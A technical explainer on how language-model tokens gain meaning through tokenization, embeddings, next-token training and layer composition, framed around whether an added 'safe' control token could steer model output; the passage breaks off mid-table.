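# How tokens get their meaning in language models, and whether control tokens can set behaviour

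## Tokens, vectors and base models

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and calculates the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. These items, called tokens, are words, parts of words, single bytes, or markers that a developer has added by hand. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights, often billions of them) until its predictions fit a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. A model that has had only this training is a base model.

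Suppose a developer adds a token named "safe" to a finished base model's vocabulary and puts it in front of every prompt, hoping for less harmful text. The token will probably shift the predictions somewhat, since every token in the input can affect them, but the shift will have nothing to do with safety, and a token named "banana" would be just as useful. For the token to work, the model must have learned in training to associate it with safe text, and that association must hold even when the rest of the prompt makes harmful text more likely.

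### From text to numbers

First, a program outside the model, called the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from the vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems, which typically had a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and struggled with any word outside it. The procedure starts from single characters plus a mark for the end of a word. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many rounds as the designer chooses. The final vocabulary is the starting symbols plus one new symbol per merge.

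Their toy example has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to the end-of-word mark, because two of the words end that way. The second makes "lo", the third "low", and the fourth "er" at the end of a word. The word "lower" is not among the four, but the tokenizer applies the same merges to it in the same order and gets "low" and "er". Real tokenizers run tens of thousands of merges and end with vocabularies of roughly 30,000 to 250,000 entries. Many start with all 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any text.

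*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". All five words are common, so a tokenizer fitted on English will normally merge each into a single token, usually with the preceding space attached. It then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary list. The model receives only these five numbers, which might be 2051, 640, 12, 7718 and 36. These values are invented, and the numbering is arbitrary as long as it stays the same between training and use.

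### From numbers to a prediction

The model uses each token's number to look up one row of a table. That row is the token's input vector (also called its input embedding), a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that start out arbitrary and change during training. The five vectors for "So long and thanks for" then pass through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to a hundred or so, which combine each position's vector with those before it. The last layer's output at "for" is a single vector called the hidden state, which is computed from all five tokens.

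The model uses a second table to turn the hidden state into a prediction. This table holds an output vector (output embedding) for each vocabulary entry. To score an entry, the model multiplies the hidden state by the entry's output vector, number by number, and adds up the products. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 50,257 entries, so it computes that many scores at every step. Some models use the same table for input and output vectors (tied embeddings). In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo's (2024) survey of open models, GPT-2 and Google's Gemma each use one table, while Meta's Llama models and most of the others use two.

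The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that all the values are positive and add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Language models generate all their text this way. If the program picks "all", the text becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

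Training uses the same calculation, except that the real text supplies the next token and the model pays a penalty for having given it a low probability. The penalty is the next-token loss:

loss = −log [ exp(*h* · *u*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*h* · *u*ⱼ) ]

Here *h* is the hidden state, *u*ₜ is the output vector of the token that came next, and the sum runs over every token *j* in the vocabulary. The fraction is the softmax probability of the correct token. Its negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With the figures above and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.82 if the next token is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Training averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the weights, including both tables, in small steps to lower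 it.

The formula has no term for truth, politeness or harm. A token acquires a use in pretraining only because that use made some later token easier to predict.

### Why the name makes no difference

This calculation doesn't use a token's spelling, which is stored only in the tokenizer. If someone changed entry 640 in the tokenizer's list from "long" to "banana" and then gave the model the same five numbers, every score would be the same.

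Language models can often spell, even though they receive tokens rather than letters. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, found that the input vectors of the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa hold enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly, although training had never paired a token with its characters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained classifiers to judge from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter, for example whether "cat" contains an "a". The classifiers succeeded, and generally did better on larger models. They trace the information to several sources in the training text. For example, certain letters go with certain parts of speech, and tokenizers split related strings in different ways, so the same word appears in different pieces.

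*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) is more sceptical that the input vectors hold this knowledge. A linear classifier could extract no characters from them, so the researchers had to use a non-linear one. They conclude that the vectors do not hold the spelling, even though the models can spell out single tokens. On either view, the model learns a token's spelling from text that contains the token, and no such text exists yet for a newly added one.

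Standard models don't receive a token's spelling, but a model can be built that does. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes adding to each token's vector a sum of vectors for its first 16 bytes, and reports consistent gains for models of 40 million to 800 million weights. Itzhak and Levy had also tried supplying characters and saw almost no change in the learning curve, so the benefit is unsettled. In a model that receives spelling, a new token spelled "safe" would start with something in common with the ordinary word, and the developer's plan would be slightly less likely to fail.

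A Stanford tutorial, *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, adds "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to a tokenizer's vocabulary. The tokenizer then emits each name as one token, but the model has no vectors for these tokens until the developer adds rows to its embedding table and fills them. The library function *resize_token_embeddings* adds the rows and, by default, fills each one with the average of all the existing vectors. If a developer used it to add "safe" and "harmful" together, the two tokens would have identical vectors. Until further training separated them, the model would respond to a prompt beginning with "safe" exactly as it would to the same prompt beginning with "harmful".

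### Tokenizers built apart from their models

A developer can add a name on just one side because the tokenizer and the model are separate pieces of software, built separately. Most of a language model is learned from vast amounts of text, whereas the tokenizer, as Land and Bartolo point out, is typically built by its own algorithm from a smaller dataset. Ideally that dataset would resemble the model's training data, but often it does not. Two independent models, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, reuse the tokenizer built for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers, by contrast, fitted a new tokenizer on The Pile, the same dataset they used to train the model.

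*TokSuite* (2025) tested how much the choice of tokenizer matters by training fourteen models with the same design, training settings and mixture of languages, but each with a different tokenizer. Each model had about a billion weights, excluding the vector tables. The models differed noticeably in performance. The comparison is imperfect because all fourteen trained on about 100 billion tokens, so models whose tokenizers pack more text into each token trained on more text. *TokSuite* justifies this on the grounds that the alternative, equal text and unequal training time, seemed worse, and that good compression is one of a tokenizer's merits.

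*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) tests the mismatch by fitting tokenizers on PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia, Twitter and a mixed collection, then training BERT models (an older type that fills in blanks instead of continuing text) on a different corpus. With mismatched text, tasks that call for robustness to variation in language needed a larger vocabulary. The paper tentatively suggests that the lack of overlap limits which tokens the model can use.

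Having a "safe" token in the vocabulary guarantees only that the tokenizer can produce its number. Training may have done little with the corresponding row, because some vocabulary entries hardly ever appear in the model's training data.

### Special tokens

Ordinary tokens enter the vocabulary through merging, so each one, or a longer token built from it, was frequent in some body of text. Special tokens are defined by hand. They usually bypass the normal process of splitting text into tokens, and they mark things such as the beginning of a document or the end of a user's message. A control token is a special token intended to change how the model writes what follows, and the "safe" token is an attempt at one.

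Mistral's *Control Tokens*, a documentation page, explains why the company's developers moved from written markers to special tokens. Their first chat format put a bracketed marker before and after each user instruction and passed it through the tokenizer as ordinary text. Each marker could take up three tokens, and a user could break the format by typing the same characters in the middle of a message. In later versions the markers are token numbers that no typed text can produce, and the written form is used only to refer to them. Land and Bartolo found that some other tokenizers do convert typed markers into the special token. They also found that in many models, tokens that should be completely untrained, such as the one for masking a word, show signs of training. The likely cause is code and tutorials that spell the markers out.

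A developer can write a control label as plain text or add a special token for it, a choice that is easy to overlook. If the word "safe" goes into the prompt as plain text, with or without brackets, the tokenizer will probably turn it into the ordinary token for that word, whose vector has been shaped by a great many occurrences in training. The model can then use what it has learned about "safe", but this includes everything the corpus associates with the word, even bank vaults and baseball. A special token starts with no associations, useful or irrelevant, and users cannot forge it if the tokenizer is strict.

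### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Which effects are useful depends on the kind of model. A base model continues text. If the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" appears between a "Q:" and an "A:", the model will give a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because the web is full of question lists in this format. Without the "A:", it might produce the answer or the next question in a quiz, since both are plausible continuations.

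An instruction-tuned model is a base model whose developers have continued its training on a smaller dataset of instructions paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin put the size of such datasets at hundreds of thousands of examples. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the text it has to predict is different. Developers usually then train the model further, towards responses that people prefer and towards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. Everything after pretraining is commonly called post-training. The system prompt is opening text that the software places before the user's words without showing it to them. The developer of a tuned model can write "answer concisely and correctly" there and expect some effect, because tuning rewarded responses that followed instructions.

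Using a tuned model instead of a base model does little for the new "safe" token, because the tuning examples give instructions in ordinary words and never include the token. In either kind of model, the token needs its own training text, in which it helps the model predict what follows. It must appear before harmless documents and be missing from harmful ones, or the harmful ones must carry a different token. If the developer put "safe" at the start of every document, harmful and harmless alike, it would not indicate which kind follows, and no adjustment that made the token favour harmless text would lower the loss.

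## How next-token training gives a token its vector

The loss formula determines every adjustment that training makes to a token's vectors. For each number in the model, the training program calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number grew slightly. It then multiplies the gradient by a small factor, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the number. Most developers use an optimiser that also rescales each step based on earlier ones, but plain subtraction is enough to show how the vectors move.

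### The output vector

For a single prediction, the loss equals log Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) − *s*ₜ, where *s*ⱼ = *h* · *u*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, and *t* is the token that came next. Raising the score of a token *v* raises the first term at a rate of *p*ᵥ, the probability that the model gave to *v*. If *v* is the token that came next, raising its score also lowers the loss at a rate of 1 through the second term. Each number in *u*ᵥ changes the score at the rate of the matching number in *h*, so the gradient for the output vector is

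(*p*ᵥ − 1) *h* if *v* came next, and

*p*ᵥ *h* if it did not.

Subtracting the gradient moves the correct token's output vector towards the hidden state and every other token's output vector away from it. The size of each move depends on how wrong the token's predicted probability was. Training does this at every position for every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the token occurs nearby.

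Suppose a model has only four possible next tokens, "tea", "coffee", "gravel" and "Tuesday", and their output vectors are all (0, 0). The model reads "a cup of" and computes the hidden state *h* = (1, 0). All four scores are zero, so each token has a probability of 0.25. The next token is "tea", and the learning rate is 0.4. The gradient for "tea" is (0.25 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.75, 0), and subtracting 0.4 times this moves its output vector to (0.3, 0). The other three tokens each have a gradient of (0.25, 0) and move to (−0.1, 0). If the same hidden state comes up again, "tea" will have a probability of 0.33, and the loss on it will be 1.10 instead of 1.39.

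### The input vector

The loss also has a gradient with respect to the hidden state, Σᵥ *p*ᵥ*u*ᵥ − *u*ₜ, which is the average output vector under the model's prediction minus the output vector of the token that came next. The training program passes this gradient back through the layers to compute how the loss changes with each weight and each input vector. If a token is absent from the input, the model doesn't look up its row of the input table, so that row has no effect on the loss and its gradient is exactly zero. Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, so an unused row can still change, but that change doesn't depend on the text.

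A token in the input affects the prediction at its own position and at every later position. If a developer puts "safe" in front of a 500-token document, errors from all 500 predictions can contribute to the update of the input vector for "safe". These contributions add up to a useful change only if they tend to move the vector in similar directions.

A token's output vector therefore depends on the text before the token, and its input vector depends on the text after it. Suppose a developer puts "safe" before harmless documents and "harmful" before the rest, in random order. Both tokens follow the end of an unrelated document, so training doesn't separate their output vectors, apart from an offset if one token is more common. It does separate their input vectors, because different text follows each token.

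In the four-token example, the first step leaves all input vectors unchanged. The output vectors start at zero, so the gradient for the hidden state is also zero, and no gradient reaches the input vectors until the output vectors differ. Real models start from small random values, so the effect is weaker.

### One table or two

When a model uses the same table for input and output, each row gets the sum of the input and output gradients. The row changes at every step, even if its token is nowhere in the input. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured the two contributions during the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the total gradient size came from the output side.

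The finished tables show the same imbalance. Lopardo and colleagues compared two published versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate input and output tables, after fitting a linear map to align the tables. The shared table had an average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.72 to the separate output table and 0.53 to the separate input table, but the two versions were trained on different editions of the data. To test the cause, they trained a model with a shared table and multiplied its input gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, its table was slightly more like an input table (0.222, against 0.216 without the change) and slightly less like an output table (0.369 against 0.384). The direction fits their explanation, but the shift is small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

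Developers tie the tables mainly to save weights. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, the two tables hold 73% of all the weights, but in the 2.8-billion-weight version they hold only 9%. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion weights tie the tables, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie them, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 among those that do not. A control token acts as input, so it may work slightly less well in a tied model, where training adjusts its row mostly for predicting the token rather than responding to it. Nobody has shown that this makes a practical difference, and Lopardo and colleagues found no consistent gain in performance from boosting the input side.

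### Why tokens from similar contexts drift together

Suppose the same hidden state occurs again in the four-token model, and the next token is now "coffee". This table gives the first number of each output vector. The second number is always zero.

| Token | At the start | After "tea" came next | After "coffee" came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| coffee | 0 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| gravel | 0 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
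| Tuesday | 0 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

The vectors for "tea" and "coffee" are now close together because each moved towards the same hidden state, although the two words have never appeared in the same text. The vector for "gravel" will move in a different direction when the word follows text that produces a different hidden state, such as "a truckload of".

The random starting vectors make no difference to the outcome. If "tea" and "coffee" come next equally often after each hidden state *h*, the moves of their vectors towards *h* cancel out, on average, in the difference between the two vectors. That difference then changes by −*η*(*p*(tea) − *p*(coffee))*h*, where *η* is the learning rate. This change narrows the gap between their scores, whichever is higher, until the model gives both tokens the same probability. If "tea" is instead twice as common as "coffee" in every context where they appear,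 its score settles at ln 2, about 0.69, above that of "coffee" in each one.

Two tokens' input vectors become more similar when the same kinds of text follow both tokens, because the same changes to each vector then lower the loss. For both input and output vectors, "similar contexts" means contexts to which the model gives similar hidden states. Early in training, neither the hidden states nor the vectors are much good, so the vectors and the layers have to improve together.

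The underlying idea, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, came from linguists long before language models. Zellig Harris argued for it in 1954, and it is now known as the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth's 1957 version is the one people quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

Training gives similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts, but those tokens don't necessarily have similar meanings. Opposites, for example, fit into the same sentences. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated which words in a collection of short children's stories tend to follow the same words, giving more weight to common ones. The top matches for "happy" included "sad", "scared" and "angry". So if a control token's vector is close to that of a suitable word, this is weak evidence that the token will have the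 desired effect.

### word2vec and mutual information

It is hard to say exactly what a language model's vectors encode, because the hidden states keep changing as the layers learn. The older and much simpler program word2vec has no layers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the approach and reported learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

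The best-known version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the central word (*w*) and one for when it is a neighbour (*c*). The program goes through a text and pairs each word with every word in a small window around it. For each real pair, it also draws *k* random words as false neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors so that *w* · *c* is high for real pairs and low for false ones. It treats σ(*w* · *c*) as the probability that a pair is real, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

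Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what these products converge to if the vectors have enough numbers for each product to take any value independently. Let *N* be the total number of pairs, #(*w*) and #(*c*) the number of pairs containing each word in its role, and #(*w*, *c*) the number containing both. A given combination then turns up #(*w*, *c*) times as a real pair and, on average, *k* · #(*w*) · #(*c*) / *N* times as a false one. With *x* for the product *w* · *c*, the part of the objective that depends on it is

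#(*w*, *c*) log σ(*x*) + *k* · #(*w*) · #(*c*) / *N* · log σ(−*x*).

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so #(*w*, *c*) σ(−*x*) = *k* · #(*w*) · #(*c*) / *N* · σ(*x*). Because σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) equals *eˣ*, this gives

*w* · *c* = log [ #(*w*, *c*) · *N* / (#(*w*) · #(*c*)) ] − log *k*.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that among 1,000,000 pairs, "tea" occurs 2,000 times, "cup" 1,000 times and both together 100 times. By chance, they would occur together 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. They actually occur together 50 times as often, so their PMI is ln 50, about 3.9. With one false neighbour per real pair, log *k* is zero and the product of the two vectors should be 3.9. With five, the product should be ln 50 − ln 5 = ln 10, about 2.3.

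The result lets us calculate where the vectors of similar words end up. If "tea" and "coffee" have the same PMI with every neighbour, their vectors must have the same dot product with every neighbour's vector. If the neighbours' vectors also point in enough different directions, "tea" and "coffee" must have the same vector.

In practice the vectors are far too short for an exact match. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with 189,533 words, or about 36 billion possible pairs, and gave each vector between 100 and 1,000 numbers. With one false neighbour per real pair, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31% at length 100 and by 7% at length 1,000. Some targets are also impossible to match, because a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity and no finite vectors have that dot product. word2vec therefore only approximates the targets, and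 its objective gives more weight to frequent pairs.

Levy and Goldberg did not establish which compromise it reaches. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the problem for a simplified version of word2vec, with an approximate loss and a single vector per word. Their target is (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) divided by the average of *P*ᵢⱼ and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ, where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is the probability expected by chance. For "tea" and "cup" this is 1.92. Like PMI, it is zero for words that occur together as often as expected by chance, but for words that never occur together it is −2 rather than minus infinity.

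They then tested several sets of vectors on analogy questions, such as what word relates to "king" as "woman" relates to "man". Vectors computed directly from their target got 66% right, compared with 68% for word2vec. Vectors fitted to the raw PMI table by least squares got only 8%. So although word2vec would reach PMI with unlimited vector dimensions and training time, PMI poorly describes the vectors people actually used.

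### From word pairs to next tokens

The PMI formula carries over to language models with one extra term. The next-token loss is lowest when each probability equals the true frequency of the token in that context. The score must then be log *P*(token | context), plus a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels in softmax. By the definition of PMI,

log *P*(token | context) = PMI(token, context) + log *P*(token).

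In the same example, "tea" accounts for 100 of the 1,000 pairs with "cup", so its probability given "cup" is 0.1, and ln 0.1 = −2.3. Adding its PMI with "cup" (3.9) to the log of its overall probability (ln 0.002 = −6.2) also gives −2.3. PMI removes the effect of how common each token is, but a language model's scores have to include it, because common tokens are more likely to come next.

A language model also uses all the preceding text as context, whereas word2vec uses a single word. The same word pairs recur thousands of times, but most long passages occur only once, so the language model cannot simply learn a table of counts. It has to give similar hidden states to passages that are likely to continue in similar ways.

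Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied an idealised model in which training can set the vector for each context freely instead of computing it with layers. They use a table with a row for each token and a column for each context, containing a 1 if the token ever follows the context and a 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average, then break the table down into independent patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. With long training, the token and context vectors come to reflect these patterns. In a small made-up dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the largest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. The animal category emerges without labels because the same descriptions lead to "dog" and "shark".

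*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), which this work builds on, divides the scores into two parts. One part stays finite and depends on how often each possible token follows each context. The other keeps growing during training and depends only on which tokens can follow each context. If training on a fixed dataset continued indefinitely, the difference in score between possible and impossible continuations would become far larger than the difference between common and rare ones. Large models usually go through most of their text only once or a few times, so they may stop well short of this.

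### What training learns first

The simplified word2vec of Karkada, Simon and colleagues learns patterns one at a time, strongest first. A pattern of strength *λ* (an eigenvalue of the target table) takes about (1/*λ*) ln(*λ*/*s*²) units of time to emerge, where *s* is its small initial size in the vectors. If *s*² is 0.0001, a pattern of strength 10 takes 1.2 units and a pattern of strength 1 takes 9.2. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. The words closest to the first were names such as "Jones", "Scott" and "Gary". By the hundredth pattern, the closest words had no obvious theme. Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive the same strongest-first order for next-token prediction, but only for a squared-error loss rather than the usual one.

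Im and colleagues show that in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, the order of learning also depends on the part of the network. They derive formulas for all the weights early in training, assuming a small learning rate *η* and weights that start near zero. After *s* steps, the output table grows roughly in proportion to *sη* and reflects which tokens directly follow which. The weights that carry information from earlier positions grow with (*sη*)² and reflect which words appear anywhere earlier in the text. The attention weights, which decide how much each earlier position counts, grow with (*sη*)⁴. While *sη* is well below 1, each of these three sets of weights is much smaller than the one before it. The four-token example has the same cause, since nothing below the output vectors can learn until those vectors differ.

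Lopardo and colleagues also found that output vectors changed faster than input vectors in a version of OLMo-1B with separate tables for the two. After 20,000 steps, the output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. The slower change in input vectors is inconvenient for control tokens, because a control token's effect depends on its input vector and on layers that respond to it.

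### Frequency

The formula that Im and colleagues derive for the output table also shows how much frequency matters. The entry linking token *i* to a following token *j* is

*P*(*i*) · *P*(*j* | *i*) − *P*(*i*)/*V*,

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Both terms contain *P*(*i*), the share of the text that token *i* makes up. If two tokens have exactly the same habits, but one makes up a thousandth of the text and the other a millionth, the associations of the rarer one will start out growing a thousand times more slowly.

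word2vec reduces this effect on purpose, by randomly skipping many occurrences of very common words. Otherwise it would spend much of its limited capacity on words such as "the" and "and", which say little about their neighbours. Next-token training normally has no such correction, and each token gets as much training as the text happens to provide.

A control token can appear often in the training data. If documents average 1,000 tokens and half of them begin with "safe", the token makes up about one in 2,000 tokens of the corpus, which is as common as many everyday words. If a developer labels only one document in 10,000, the token's share falls to about one in ten million.

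Lopardo and colleagues also plotted vector length against token frequency for OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, or 20 billion tokens. Output vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in the English sample they used for counting, but shorter again for the most frequent ones. One possible reason is that a token like "the" follows so many different hidden states that their pulls on its vector partly cancel. The lengths of input vectors hardly varied with frequency, and nearly all were between 0.8 and 1.0, close to where they had started.

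Nearly all the updates to a rare token's output vector push it slightly away from hidden states where a different token came next. Its input vector doesn't change for long stretches of training. If a token never occurs in the training data, the only updates it gets are these small pushes to its output vector.

### How much of this holds in large models

Im and colleagues first checked their formulas on a small three-layer transformer with a 3,000-word vocabulary, trained on the children's stories. After 100 passes through the data, the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, and the learned weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the predicted ones. They designed this model to fit the theory closely. It has only attention layers, and each word's input vector is fixed, with a single 1 in it, rather than learned. They also tested Pythia-1.4B, which has the usual components and was trained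 on web text, books and code. It matched the predictions well early in training and then moved away from them, beginning with the lower layers. Transformers seem to start by learning simple associations between words, which later training builds on.

Other evidence comes from fully trained models. How often two months appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that if this were exactly true, the vectors for the months in a word2vec-like model would form a closed loop, with each month's two main coordinates given by the cosine and sine of its place in the year. The months do form such a circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. Similar calculations predict an open curve for historical years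 and a rough map for the American states. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to explain why vectors for major and minor chords form the circle of fifths from music theory.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted every count of two months occurring together from their Wikipedia table. The months still formed a circle in the right order because other words supplied the information. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". A token's vector depends on many weak associations across the vocabulary, so removing the most obvious ones may not change it much. This helps make ordinary words reliable, but it also makes it hard for a developer to remove an unwanted association by filtering out the sentences that state it.

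Word counts and large models may arrive at matching results in different ways. The proofs cover only word2vec-like models, and a transformer could form a circle of months for other reasons, such as its usefulness in working out which month comes five months after November. A single vector per token also cannot separate a word's different uses. The vector for "May" has to cover both the month and the more common verb, and the researchers left it out of the experiment with the deleted counts. In a large language model, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle with each successive layer.

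## How the layers build meaning from tokens in context

A token's input vector is the same wherever the token appears, but the layers make the token's effect on the prediction depend on the surrounding text. The vector at each position starts as the token's input vector, and each layer adds to it twice. The attention component adds a mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. The feed-forward component then adds the result of a calculation on that position's vector alone. The running total after any layer is called a hidden state.

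### One token, several senses

The word "safe" can mean a strongbox or describe a baseball runner who has reached base without being put out. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the first for strongboxes and the second for baseball, and the input vector for "safe" is (0.5, 0.5). In "The burglar cracked the safe", attention gives "burglar" a weight of 0.8. If the vector for "burglar" is (1, 0) and the other words contribute nothing, adding 0.8 times that vector to the input vector for "safe" gives (1.3, 0.5). In "The umpire called him safe", "umpire" has the vector (0, 1) and gets the same weight, so the result is (0.5, 1.3).

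Let the output vector for "door" be (2, 0) and the one for "and" be (1, 1). The score for "and" is 1.8 in both sentences, while the score for "door" is 2.6 in the burglar sentence and 1.0 in the umpire sentence. After softmax, "door" is 2.2 times as likely as "and" in the first sentence and 0.45 times as likely in the second. Real layers multiply the vectors by learned matrices before adding them, and the vectors have thousands of numbers, but context separates a token's senses in the same general way.

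In models that generate text from left to right, a position can only use what came before it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "Space", which could start "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station". The model can't add information about Seattle until it reads "Needle".

A control token at the very start of the input has nothing before it, so its hidden states are the same in every prompt, and it can affect the text only through later positions that attend to it. If a developer uses the ordinary word "safe" as the label instead, the layers have no earlier text to clarify its sense, so the model can only determine at later positions whether the label refers to harm or baseball.

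### From word pieces to words

Many words have no input vector of their own because the tokenizer splits them. Meta's Llama 2 receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces has much to do with north or east. The model still handles the word normally, so its layers must supply the meaning that the pieces lack.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the point where this happens. They took 10,000 real words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping typical endings at the end. They then used a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the hidden states at the last piece. Its accuracy was near chance in the first layers of the 32-layer model and peaked at 89% in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, so the hidden states seem to represent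 a complete word rather than just a familiar run of pieces.

They also split single-token words into pieces ("cats" into "ca" and "ts", for example) and compared the hidden state at the last piece with every input vector in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. With typos instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40%.

A word split into several tokens has no single input vector to match, so Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote out the right word, token by token, in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's hidden state worked. The model may have no single representation of those words, or it may have one that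 this method can't read.

Attention seems to gather the pieces of a word. In two-token words, the second piece attends strongly to the first in layers 2 and 3, and then this attention falls by up to 90%. The feed-forward components then supply the whole word. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the few feed-forward updates that resembled the vector for the whole word, and removed them. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect. They repeated the test with split country names and asked for the capital. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% with random updates removed and 41% without the updates that resembled the country's name. The capitals test is the best evidence that the model uses the assembled word, since the other tests show only that the word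 can be recovered.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read nearby tokens off the hidden states of Llama 2 and Llama 3. At most positions, the current and previous tokens remained fairly easy to read in the early layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply. The model can still write the word out afterwards, as the repetition test showed, so the tokens are probably recoverable from the identity of the word even when a linear classifier can't read them directly.

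Feucht and colleagues used this drop to list the units that each model treats as single items. For Llama 2 on Wikipedia, 44.9% of the listed sequences were multi-token words or names, but the method missed most of the words and names in the text. For Llama 3, only 5% were, though the list also included longer phrases such as "gold medalists". The drop therefore gives some evidence of which units a model has stored, but it is a poor way to count them.

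A written control label that spans several tokens can work as a unit in the same way, if it appeared often enough in training for the layers to store the combination. A special token is a single token, so the layers don't have to combine its parts.

### Models whose input vectors never change

A model can use a word that is split into several tokens, even though the word has no row of its own in the input table. Words that are single tokens may not need learned rows either. Bochkov (2025) tested this in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* by drawing each token as a small black-and-white image and using a fixed formula to turn the image into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Training updated the layers as usual but never changed these vectors. The models had 200 million to 500 million weights and trained on about 9 billion tokens.

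The fixed vectors grouped tokens mainly by length, not meaning. Even so, a model with fixed vectors and one with learned vectors had nearly identical loss curves. The images used for the fixed vectors show spelling, which could help, since "walk" and "walked" look alike. When Bochkov replaced the images with random noise, the model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

The paper also claims that fixed vectors improve reasoning, because a model with them scored 22.29% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, while its counterpart with learned vectors scored 11.37%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options, so the gap isn't evidence about reasoning and probably reflects how the models handled the answer format.

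*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a better comparison. Each of 49,152 tokens got its own 16-digit binary number, repeated 128 times to fill a vector of 2,048 numbers. Token 640, for example, has the code 0000001010000000. Each of the five models had 1.7 to 1.8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. One used learned input vectors, and the other four used variants of the fixed codes.

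| Test | Learned vectors | Fixed codes (range of four models) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose a plausible continuation) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
| PIQA (choose a workable way to do a task) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |
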